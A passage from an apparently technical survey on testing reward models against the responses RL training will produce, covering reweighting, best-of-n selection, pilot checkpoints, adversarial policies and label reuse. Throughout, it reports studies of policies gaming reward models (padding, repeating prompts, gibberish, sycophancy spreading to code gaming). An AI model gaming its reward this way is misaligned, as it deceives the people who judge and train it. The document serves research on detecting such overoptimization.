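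The usual check on such weights is the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ². It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. In the example, the effective size of a large sample is about 10% of its actual size, so 1,000 weighted responses give about as much information as 100 drawn directly from the tilted distribution.

The effective sample size can mislead when the sample is small. A sample of sixteen responses has an 85% chance of containing no padded ones. If ten are plain and six are good, the effective sample size is 8.7, yet the weighted pool has no padded responses, while the tilt has 30%. Replacing one plain response with a padded one lowers the effective size to 1.8, and the padded response takes 74% of the weight. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but the sample may have missed a rare, heavily weighted response even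 when the effective size is high.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples for accurate estimates and fails with far fewer, where KL is the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. This means about 150 responses per prompt at 5 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats.

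Even these figures can be too optimistic, because KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which plays down rare but very large ones (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026). The χ² divergence is a stricter measure. It averages the squared weights and directly determines the effective sample size (*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, 2020). In the example, the tilt is 1.05 nats from the initial policy, so exp(KL) is 2.9, but the evaluator needs 9.8 responses for each effective one.

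Reweighting can fail completely at the β used in a real run. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.005 with rewards in units of roughly one standard deviation. At that β, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another gets e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the weight. Even with β at 0.0115, which includes the larger of their two estimated additions to β, the factor is around 6,000. In either case, the top-scoring response to each prompt will usually get nearly all the weight, however many responses the evaluator has drawn.

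One remedy, which the survey *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) covers, is to cap each unnormalized weight at a maximum value. Another is to use a larger β. Both make the estimate more stable by moving it back toward the initial policy, so the estimate is for a policy that has trained less.

### Keeping the best of n

When reweighting puts all the weight on one response, the evaluator might as well keep only that response. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A pairwise test needs at least two responses per prompt, so the evaluator repeats the procedure with a new batch of n responses. With 200 prompts, two batches per prompt and n = 64, the evaluator generates and scores 25,600 responses but labels only 400.

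Let F be the share of the initial policy's responses that score lower than a given response. If ties are rare, best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by n · Fⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, a response near the top becomes almost 16 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which uses the same factor to train models for best-of-n, notes that the factor depends only on a response's rank. The tilt also depends on the size of the score differences. If the padded responses in the example scored 1.2 instead of 1.0, their share of the tilt would rise from 30% to 76%, but best-of-n would return them as often as before.

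Averaging the logarithm of n · Fⁿ⁻¹ over the selected responses gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and the initial policy:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. Many papers state this bound as an equality, but the true value is lower when the same response is likely to appear several times in a batch. The bound is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,024. Because it grows with the logarithm of n, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

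In the three-response example, best-of-7 has a bound of 1.09 nats, close to the tilt's 1.05, but its results are quite different:

| | Initial policy | Tilt, β = 0.1 | Best-of-7 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain responses | 60% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Good responses | 39% | 58% | 90% | 53% |
| Padded responses | 1% | 30% | 7% | 47% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Average gold reward | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
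| Accuracy on pairs of different types | 96% | 25% | 29% | 0% |

The bound is loose here, which explains part of the difference. The actual divergence of best-of-7 is 0.80 nats, and matching the tilt's 1.05 nats takes about 15 samples. But even best-of-15 returns padded responses only 14% of the time, less than half as often as the tilt.

Best-of-7 has the highest average gold reward in the table but an accuracy of only 29%. Accuracy is low because selection has removed nearly all the plain responses, which the reward model ranked correctly, and most of the remaining pairs of different response types contain a good response and a padded one. Selection has helped so far, as the high gold reward shows, but the low accuracy means further selection will probably hurt.

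An evaluator can build best-of-k pools for every k from 1 to N from a single labelled sample of N scored responses per prompt. Each response is weighted by the probability that it is the best of a random subset of k. For the response ranked i-th from the bottom, this is C(i−1, k−1)/C(N, k), where C counts combinations. With N = 64 and k = 8, the top response gets a weight of one eighth, and lower-ranked responses get less. The evaluator can then see at which k the gold reward begins to fall, though the pools with k close to N are unreliable because they depend on a handful of responses.

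Other variants come closer to the tilted distribution. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the top one. This is sampling by the self-normalized weights, so it has the same problem at small β. At very large β, it is nearly the same as plain sampling.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of a tilt with the same average reward. Real scores are seldom uniform, but converting them to percentiles makes them so. The method then approximates a tilt by percentile, which, like best-of-n, ignores how far a response's score exceeds the others. Ordinary best-of-n also approaches the tilt as n grows, but according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for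 LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), this result requires bounded rewards and some regularity conditions.

Rejection sampling, in the statistical sense, reproduces the tilt exactly. (Some papers, including Gao and colleagues', use the term to mean best-of-n.) The evaluator accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score, and discards the rest. In the example, the evaluator accepts every padded response, about 5% of good ones and 0.7% of plain ones, or 1 response in 30 overall. A learned reward model often has no known maximum score, and if the evaluator sets r_max too low, the responses that score above it will be too rare in the pool.

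### How far selection reaches

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n does at any practical n, at least as measured by KL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) ran reinforcement learning on a simple sentiment task with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats per response. Reaching 3 nats with best-of-n requires an n of about 50, and reaching 12 would require more than 400,000.

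More recent runs can go much further. Wang and colleagues logged the KL per token between each policy and its starting point. With the two edits that made headers less rewarding without causing runaway length, policies moved up to 0.09 nats per token further than a control run, and up to 0.11 in a repeat with GRPO. At 500 tokens, roughly the average length when those runs began, that adds 45 to 55 nats per response to the control run's movement. Matching 45 nats with best-of-n would take about 10²⁰ samples. Three of the six edits they analyzed added less than 0.01 nats per token in the main runs, or under 5 nats per response, so the distance depends heavily on the reward model.

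These figures overstate how far out of reach a trained policy is, because much of its movement may have little to do with reward. A shift of 0.1 nats per token makes the average token only about 10% more likely, but the shifts add up over a long response. KL can also understate how much a policy has changed. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found large differences in response length that the measured KL did not reflect, and notes that KL is hard to estimate from samples. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one model collapsed into severe overoptimization, while a smaller model and a larger one did not at similar KL.

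*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) covers the task of writing code that draws a described image. The team compared the rewards of later reinforcement learning checkpoints with those of a very early one, keeping the best of n attempts from each. The later checkpoints' lead shrank as n grew, and fitted lines suggested that it would vanish somewhere between 10⁶ and 10⁸ attempts. The team concluded that best-of-n would need about a million candidates to match what training achieved within 1,000 steps. This is an extrapolation for one task, and the paper contrasts it with mathematics, where Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed at 100 to 1,000 attempts. A best-of-64 pool may therefore represent a fairly late stage of training on one task but only the first steps on another.

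### Do selection and training exploit the same errors?

Gao and colleagues made the classic comparison in 2022. They used GPT-3 models as policies, a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on its labels. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the average gain in gold reward followed

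best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, different for each method and unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The formulas imply that best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions at n = 60,000.

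Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each training step changes the policy left by the previous one. They concluded that researchers should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak.

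This suggests choosing n by proxy reward. The evaluator uses earlier runs to estimate the average score that training usually reaches, then picks the n whose selected responses have the same average score. The evidence for this approach comes from small models in one family and from averages over many prompts. Results on a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a gold reward below the initial policy's average, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had the highest gold reward of all.

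Later work explains why the curves turn down and shows that they don't have to. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average gold reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as selection by best-of-n or best-of-Poisson gets stronger. They also built a test in which the proxy was wrong only about the top few percent of 60,000 responses to one prompt. Errors in the top 5% would affect only one in twenty responses in a plain sample. With those errors, a well-chosen soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

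Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on problems with known answers. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a public reward model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a harder reasoning benchmark, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute this to atypical responses that the reward model misjudges. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that a response was atypical. Subtracting this error from the reward model's score kept accuracy on the mathematics problems at 81.1% with n = 512. On the harder benchmark, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response gave 22.1%. Best-of-n therefore seems to find the unusual, overrated responses that a reward-model test should include.

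The same pattern appears in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that selecting from larger batches of candidate actions increasingly favors ones with overly optimistic scores, and that softer selection helps modestly. But selection doesn't always cause hacking. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose among several candidate actions at each turn of a task. A judge flagged only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts as reward hacking, and none of the best-of-n settings had significantly more than its baseline. However, these hacks would have fooled the tests that decided success, while the selector picked actions by apparent progress, so the result is only weak evidence about responses that fool the selector itself.

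None of these four studies trained a policy against the same scores for comparison. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selection with an idealized form of training by exact calculation over five possible outputs. The tilt stands in for training, with λ = 1/β up to 20. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

| Output | Initial probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
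|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The initial policy's average gold reward is 0.31. Under proxy A, the tilt raises this average to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40 at λ = 20. Best-of-n raises it to 0.68 and then lowers it to 0.10 as n approaches 4,096, when it nearly always returns output e. Under proxy B, both methods lower the gold reward from the start. An evaluator would easily find proxy B's error in a plain sample, because half the responses are output a. Proxy A's worst error appears only once in 200 responses.

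The endpoint for best-of-n is lower partly because of where Wahi stopped. At λ = 20 the tilt has an average proxy reward of 0.923, which best-of-n reaches at n = 51. The two methods then have almost the same gold reward, 0.40 and 0.39, roughly as expected from Gao and colleagues' plots. But the tilt produces output d 47% of the time and output e 33%, compared with 65% and 23% for best-of-51. A pool with the right average reward can still contain errors in the wrong proportions, so an evaluator should check accuracy by type of response as well as overall.

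A second example from Wahi shows that KL measures the size of a policy's change but not its direction. The reward model overrates a policy at 0.013 nats more than it overrates a policy at 0.28 nats, because the first moves toward the overrated output and the second moves away from it.

Wahi acknowledges that the tilt is a simplified model of training. Real training changes weights that all prompts share, so a trick that earns a high reward on one prompt can spread to others where the initial policy almost never used it. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, so if none of the 64 responses to a prompt is padded, the pool will contain no padded response to that prompt, even if training on other prompts would have taught the policy to pad.

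Training also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, whereas best-of-n depends only on their order. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. If its scores for a policy's responses are almost equal, best-of-n still picks the best response, but training gets a weak signal and improves the policy slowly. A pool built by selection can show which responses a reward model overrates, but not how quickly training will reach them.

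### Comparing several reward models

Selection makes it harder to compare candidate reward models, because each one selects a different pool. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring response in a batch is often one that the reward model has scored too high. If an evaluator selects responses with one candidate and then tests every candidate on them, the test will overrepresent that candidate's errors much more than the others'.

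A small change to the three-response example shows how unfair this can be. Good responses now make up 38%, and a fourth type, boastful responses, makes up 1% and has a gold reward of 0.2. Reward model A gives padded responses 1.0 and boastful ones 0.2, and reward model B does the opposite. The two models are equally good. But when A selects the pool by best-of-64, 47% of the pool is padded and nearly all the rest is good. A then orders every pair of different types incorrectly, and B orders every one correctly. If B selects the pool, the result is reversed.

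One solution is a union pool, which merges the responses that each candidate reward model selects from the same large sample of the initial policy's responses. The evaluator labels the merged responses and scores all of them with every candidate. In the example, half the pool comes from each reward model, so both have an accuracy of 50%, excluding pairs of a padded and a boastful response, which have equal gold rewards. With five candidates, 200 prompts and two selections per prompt from each candidate, the pool would need at most 2,000 labels, and fewer if the selections overlap.

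In a union pool, a severe flaw in one candidate reward model has much less effect on its overall accuracy, because with ten candidates only about a tenth of the responses are that model's own selections. The evaluator can record which candidate selected each response and report accuracy separately for each source. A candidate's accuracy on its own selections indicates how it may fail when a policy trains against it. Its accuracy on the others' selections is evidence of general reliability, but many of those responses would never become common in its own training run.

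The alternative is to label a separate pool for each candidate. This is closer to training, where each reward model shapes only its own policy's responses. But accuracy is then hard to compare across candidates, because one pool may contain mostly close calls and another mostly obvious differences. It is better to compare the average gold reward of the selected responses, using the same prompts, sampled responses and n for every candidate. In the example, the responses selected by each reward model would average 0.52, correctly showing a tie.

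With reweighting, the evaluator can label one large plain sample and compute separate weights for each candidate, so a new reward model requires no new labels. This works only while the effective sample size stays reasonable for every candidate, which it may not at realistic values of β. A union pool goes out of date more easily. A reward model added after the pool is finished has selected none of its responses, so that model's worst errors may be missing. It can then look better than the earlier candidates until the evaluator adds and labels its selections.

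The scale of the scores also affects the tilt. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so at the same β, a candidate reward model with more widely spread scores produces a more extreme pool. Whether to correct for this depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels differences in spread, so an evaluator planning to train with GRPO should put all candidates on a common scale for each prompt before tilting. RLOO, which Wang and colleagues used in most of their runs, has no such step. The reward models in their main analysis differed in spread by a factor of up to 1.6, which changed how fast the policies moved, so an evaluator planning to train with RLOO should keep the raw differences. Best-of-n gives the same pool either way because it uses only the ranking.

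## Checkpoints from pilot training runs

Selection and reweighting can't supply responses that appear only after many updates, or tricks that have spread from one prompt to others. An evaluator can get these before the main run by sampling checkpoints from a pilot run. But pilot runs require compute, and they often use a different reward model from the one under test.

### What each kind of pilot run offers

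The easiest checkpoints to obtain come from an earlier run of the same pipeline, because they require no new training. If the prompts, algorithm and length limit have not changed, the checkpoints show how the pipeline tends to change responses, for instance by making them longer. But they also reflect the earlier run's initial policy and reward model. If the team has since fixed a flaw in that reward model, many of the responses may exploit a flaw that no longer exists.

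A team can also train a smaller policy against the real candidate reward model. The compute needed to generate text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a policy a tenth of the size needs about 90% less, though scoring each response takes as much compute as before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a policy with 410 million parameters, partly because Gao and colleagues had found that policy size did not affect the shape of the overoptimization curve. Small and large policies may still exploit different errors in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. A small policy's checkpoints may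 therefore produce too much padding and too few exploits that take skill, such as convincing but invalid proofs.

A short training run against each candidate reward model is the most direct way to see which of its errors a policy learns to exploit first. Ten runs of 60 steps take about as much compute as one run of 600, but it is hard to know how short a run can be. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the gap between reward and true performance widened from the first steps of the runs where hacking occurred. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward for a search model's behavior rose with its real accuracy at first, and the two diverged only around step 1,000 to 1,300.

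The length of a pilot can also change which candidate looks better, as in Wang and colleagues' reversal between steps 30 and 200. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against language models that acted as judges. They rated the policies with a larger judge, using Elo, a chess system that turns wins and losses into a score. The policy trained against one specially trained judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the same judge never reached 803 but was at 542 at step 460. A pilot that stopped near the first policy's peak would have favored the specially trained judge, while one that ran to step 460 would have favored the off-the-shelf one.

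A pilot run with a weak KL penalty can reach the main run's KL distances from the starting policy, and go beyond them, in fewer steps. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on this distance, and the penalty acted much like stopping early. But the runs with a penalty had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so a pilot with a weak penalty may understate how much the reward model will overrate responses in the main run.

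### Policies trained to find errors

A pilot run can also search for a reward model's errors on purpose. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. With r₁ as the target's score and r₂ as the second model's, the policy's reward was

r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ is above T(x), and r₁ − C otherwise

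T(x) is the target's average score for the initial policy's responses to the prompt, and C is a constant that keeps the reward in the second case always lower than in the first. The policy first has to score above that average, and then gains most by lowering the second model's score, because λ was between 8 and 12. The team kept only responses on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly.

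For comparison, the team trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted a success when the reward model preferred the response that human judges considered worse.

| Target reward model | Success rate, overtrained policy | Success rate, adversarial policy | An error the adversarial policy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
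| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | High scores for long answers with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | High scores for answers without punctuation |

Training an adversarial policy took about 192 GPU-hours, the same as training an ordinary one. The whole method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training, because it included two rounds of finding errors and retraining the reward model.

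These responses show that a reward model can be wrong, but ordinary training may not lead a policy to the same errors. The overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The errors still seem to matter, because after the team added about 1,000 adversarial examples to a reward model's training data, policies trained against it kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy on adversarial responses separately, as a stress test, and leave those responses out of any estimate of accuracy during training.

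If both reward models overrate the same kind of response, training does not push the policy to produce it. An evaluator who relies only on this method could therefore miss a bias that most reward models share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Sampling by KL distance

Step numbers are hard to compare across runs because the learning rate, the penalty and the reward model all affect how fast a policy changes. An evaluator can instead compare checkpoints by their KL divergence from the initial policy, estimated from sampled responses.

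It is reasonable to space checkpoints evenly in d, the square root of the KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues' formula for gold reward under reinforcement learning is a function of d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the same formula fits win rates for methods without a reward model, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. In a pilot run that reaches 100 nats, five such checkpoints would be at 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100 nats.

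Wolf and colleagues tested their policies every 300 steps during runs of 6,000 steps, then grouped the results by KL before averaging over random seeds. Policies trained against the team's first reward model collapsed beyond about 200 nats, where the gold reward became negative. A pool that stopped at 100 nats would have missed the collapse. The last pilot checkpoint should therefore be at least as far from the initial policy as the main run is likely to go.

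Matching KL doesn't guarantee similar responses, so the evaluator should also compare the checkpoint's average response length and proxy reward with those of earlier full-scale runs, where known. Both responses in a test pair should come from the same checkpoint, because training compares responses from the same policy. Pairing an early response with a late one tests whether the reward model can tell the two stages apart, which is often easier than ranking two responses from the same checkpoint.

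Saving sample responses takes less storage than saving model weights. Raychev and colleagues saved responses every 10 steps but weights only every 50. The responses are enough for labelling, but the evaluator needs the weights to sample more responses or to calculate how likely a checkpoint is to produce a given one.

### Errors that do not transfer

A policy learns to exploit the reward model it trains against, so a second reward model may look accurate on responses from that policy's checkpoints even if it would fail when a policy trains against it.

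Bukharin and colleagues tested whether errors found in one reward model also appeared in the others. Errors found in the Skywork model transferred weakly, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. However, the method itself limits transfer, because the 70B Nemotron model was the second reward model in the searches against both of the others, and those searches favored responses that it scored poorly. The lack of transfer from the 70B model to the 340B one is more informative, because that search used a different second model.

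Errors from ordinary pilot runs should transfer more often, since nothing steers the policy away from biases that reward models share. Exploiting one reward may also make a policy more prone to exploit others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a policy to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. These results show transfer between tasks, which may not extend to two reward models for the same task.

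Responses from a borrowed checkpoint are therefore better evidence that a reward model is flawed than that it is sound. If a candidate reward model overrates them, the error is real, although a policy trained against that candidate might not exploit it. If the candidate scores them correctly, its worst errors may be on other responses. Borrowed checkpoints also make comparisons unfair when one of the candidates trained the policy, just as best-of-n does when one candidate selects the pool. To avoid this, the evaluator can run a short pilot against every candidate and merge the responses, or use checkpoints trained against a reward model that isn't being compared.

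### Does a fixed reward model become less accurate?

Two studies that tested a fixed reward on the changing policy's own responses got very different results. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained small policies with a reward model fitted to 50,000 comparisons collected before training. During training, they sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and checked how often the reward model agreed with the gold reward. Agreement generally fell in most tasks and was at times near 50%, which is no better than guessing.

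Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy to solve mathematics problems. The reward was a language model's estimated probability that the final answer was correct. They used 1,024 labelled responses from other models to adjust these probabilities to match the real share of correct answers, then kept the reward fixed. Over 25,600 responses in 100 training steps, the reward's AUROC was 0.956, meaning that a random correct response scored higher than a random incorrect one about 96% of the time. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run.

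| | Singhal and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Simple generation tasks, such as using as many listed words as possible | Mathematics problems |
| Gold reward | Calculated by a program | Answer key |
| Policy size | 125 million or 1.3 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Responses during training | About 128,000 | 25,600 |
| Measure | Agreement on two responses to the same prompt | AUROC over all prompts and steps |

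Part of the difference comes from the measures. A reward model can raise its AUROC over all prompts by scoring responses to easy problems higher than responses to hard ones. Suppose a policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A reward model that gives every response to an easy problem the same high score and every response to a hard one the same low score would have an AUROC of 0.90, counting ties as half, but it couldn't rank two responses to the same problem. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, when only one of eight responses to a problem was correct, the reward ranked it first 59.3% of the time. That is far better than the 12.5% expected by chance, but less impressive than 0.956.

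The steady gap between reward and truth also doesn't show whether the ranking got worse during the run, because overrated and underrated responses can cancel out in an average. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not report AUROC separately for each step, so the ranking could have worsened without changing the overall AUROC much.

Falling agreement can also exaggerate how much a reward model has deteriorated. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt often become more alike and therefore harder to rank. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that reward models often give nearly identical scores to such responses late in training. An evaluator can check for this by comparing accuracy across checkpoints on pairs with similar gold-reward gaps.

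Noisy labels can't explain the contrast, since both studies had exact gold rewards for their main tasks. The source of the training reward may matter more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a run in which the reward treated the policy's own most common answer as correct. Within about 260 steps, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the reward kept rising. The policy could increase its reward by giving the same answer more consistently, whether or not that answer was right.

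Agnihotri and Kapoor probably benefited from the size of their reward model, which had 26 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the policy. Raychev and colleagues also found substantial benefits from larger judges, including judges larger than the policy. It may also have helped that the mathematics reward was slightly too low on average, since a policy gains little by producing responses that the reward scores too low. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that when random errors made a reward underestimate response quality, the trained policy ended up better than its reward suggested.

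Harder problems weakened the result. In a second run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the initial policy mostly failed, and added partial credit for correct early steps. Over 50 steps, AUROC on the policy's responses was 0.89, and the average estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. The reward had gone from underestimating correctness to overestimating it, but the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, and there was no sign of hacking.

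How long the run needs to be remains an open question. One hundred steps would reveal hacking that starts immediately, but not a separation like the one that appeared after 1,000 steps in *What Broke & Why*. Both main runs used a single random seed, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the reward. Their result shows that a fixed reward can stay reliable for a while on problems with clear answers. It is weak evidence that a reward model for open-ended conversation would stay reliable over a long run.

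### Reusing labels with likelihood ratios

Labelling new responses from every checkpoint is expensive. An evaluator who has labelled responses from one checkpoint can instead reweight them to estimate accuracy at another. Ackermann and colleagues use this idea to retrain reward models. For a labelled pair of responses from the initial policy π₁, the weight for a later policy πᵢ is

w = [πᵢ(y_c | x) · πᵢ(y_r | x)] / [π₁(y_c | x) · π₁(y_r | x)]

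The probability that a human prefers one response over the other doesn't depend on which policy produced them, so it cancels out of the weights. The method trains the policy for a while, calculates the weights, retrains the reward model on the existing labels with those weights, and continues training the policy. For a 1-billion-parameter model, calculating the weights took about 10 minutes on eight GPUs.

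With this method, the win rate of a policy that summarized online posts rose from 62.9% to 73.6% against reference summaries, averaged over three seeds. But it is unclear how much the weights contributed, because the retrained reward models learned from almost equally weighted pairs. The raw weights vary so widely that the team raised them to the power 0.001. If each response in a pair has become 150 times as likely, this step reduces the pair's weight from about 22,000 to 1.01.

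Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to keep each new policy near the previous policy instead of the initial one. In a comparison with one seed, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training and 67.5% with only the penalty changed. With the changed penalty, retraining the reward model once gave 68.6%, and retraining it twice gave 71.7%. They report the reward model's accuracy only for a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. There they used the full weights, and retraining restored accuracy near the current policy.

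To apply the same ratios to a test pool, the evaluator replaces π₁ with the checkpoint that produced the labelled pairs and πᵢ with the checkpoint of interest. The evaluator then calculates accuracy the same way as with weights based on exp(r/β), but the ratios reflect how training actually changed the policy, including any effects that spread between prompts. Computing them requires access to both checkpoints, so this method saves labelling but still requires training the policy.

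This works only when the two checkpoints are close, because the effective sample size falls quickly as they move apart. If the log ratio for a single response is roughly normally distributed, the effective sample size for checkpoints K nats apart is about exp(−4K) times the number of pairs. For 1,000 labelled pairs, that is about 670 at 0.1 nats, 135 at 0.5 nats and 18 at 1 nat. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes the estimate more stable, but with a power as low as 0.001 the estimate is practically the unweighted accuracy on the original pool.

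A better option is to label some pairs from several checkpoints and weight each pair by its probability under the target policy divided by its average probability across those checkpoints. If four checkpoints contribute equally and the target is one of them, no pair can have a weight above four. Pairs from the other three add information where the policies overlap, and the limit on weights keeps a few pairs from dominating the estimate. This method still can't measure accuracy on kinds of responses that none of the checkpoints produced.

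### Refreshing the reward model during training

Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues trace the practice to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who used it to correct reward models that had too little data on high-scoring responses. In each round, developers collect preferences on the newest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Singhal and colleagues note that Meta also collected preferences at an intermediate stage of training for Llama 2 in 2023.

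Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of refreshing, with a larger reward model supplying the labels. This narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round's data. Restarting the policy from its initial state each round also helped, because policies that continued from an overoptimized checkpoint often failed to recover.

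This practice supplies pilot runs with little extra work. If every round starts from the same initial policy, the previous round's checkpoints are a natural pool for testing the next reward model. The evaluator should hold some of their responses out of that model's training data. The retrained reward model may also have new errors on responses unlike those it was trained on. In every round, the mismatch between proxy and gold rewards grew again once the policy had moved far enough. The evaluator therefore needs some responses from policies optimized further than those that produced the newest training data.

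Singhal and colleagues updated the reward model more often, using small batches of new gold labels, and its accuracy on the current policy's responses stayed above chance and sometimes improved. Newer methods try to avoid using new labels. Huang and colleagues update part of the reward model at every step, using the policy's internal states. They treat the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones. They report better win rates, but if the top-scoring response is a reward hack, the update reinforces the mistake. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes another method that updates the reward model on groups of the current policy's responses.

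Frequent updates to the reward model don't reliably prevent hacking. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the policy's confidence in its own answers served as the reward. The policy exploited a frozen scorer by about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted for 150 steps. However, the same kind of reward collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Updates also limit what a test before training can establish, because the reward model that scores later responses is no longer the one the evaluator tested. Developers who plan to update the reward model should save copies of it during the pilot and test each one on responses from later checkpoints.

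## Responses from other model families

Checkpoints show what training does to a policy, but an evaluator can get them only from a training run. Responses from other language models are much easier to obtain, and many already have labels, but they differ most from what the policy would write.

### What borrowed responses add and what they lack

An evaluator who borrows responses can often reuse labels from people, answer keys or other models. Frick and colleagues built their benchmark partly from votes that users of a chatbot-comparison site had already cast. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of about 270,000 response pairs from many models, with GPT-4o's verdict on each. Before using such data, the evaluator has to check that no candidate reward model was trained on the same pairs, because that would inflate its accuracy.

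Responses from other model families also vary more in quality than the policy's own. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 samples will all be correct, which leaves no pair of right and wrong answers to test the reward model on. Weaker models can supply the wrong answers.

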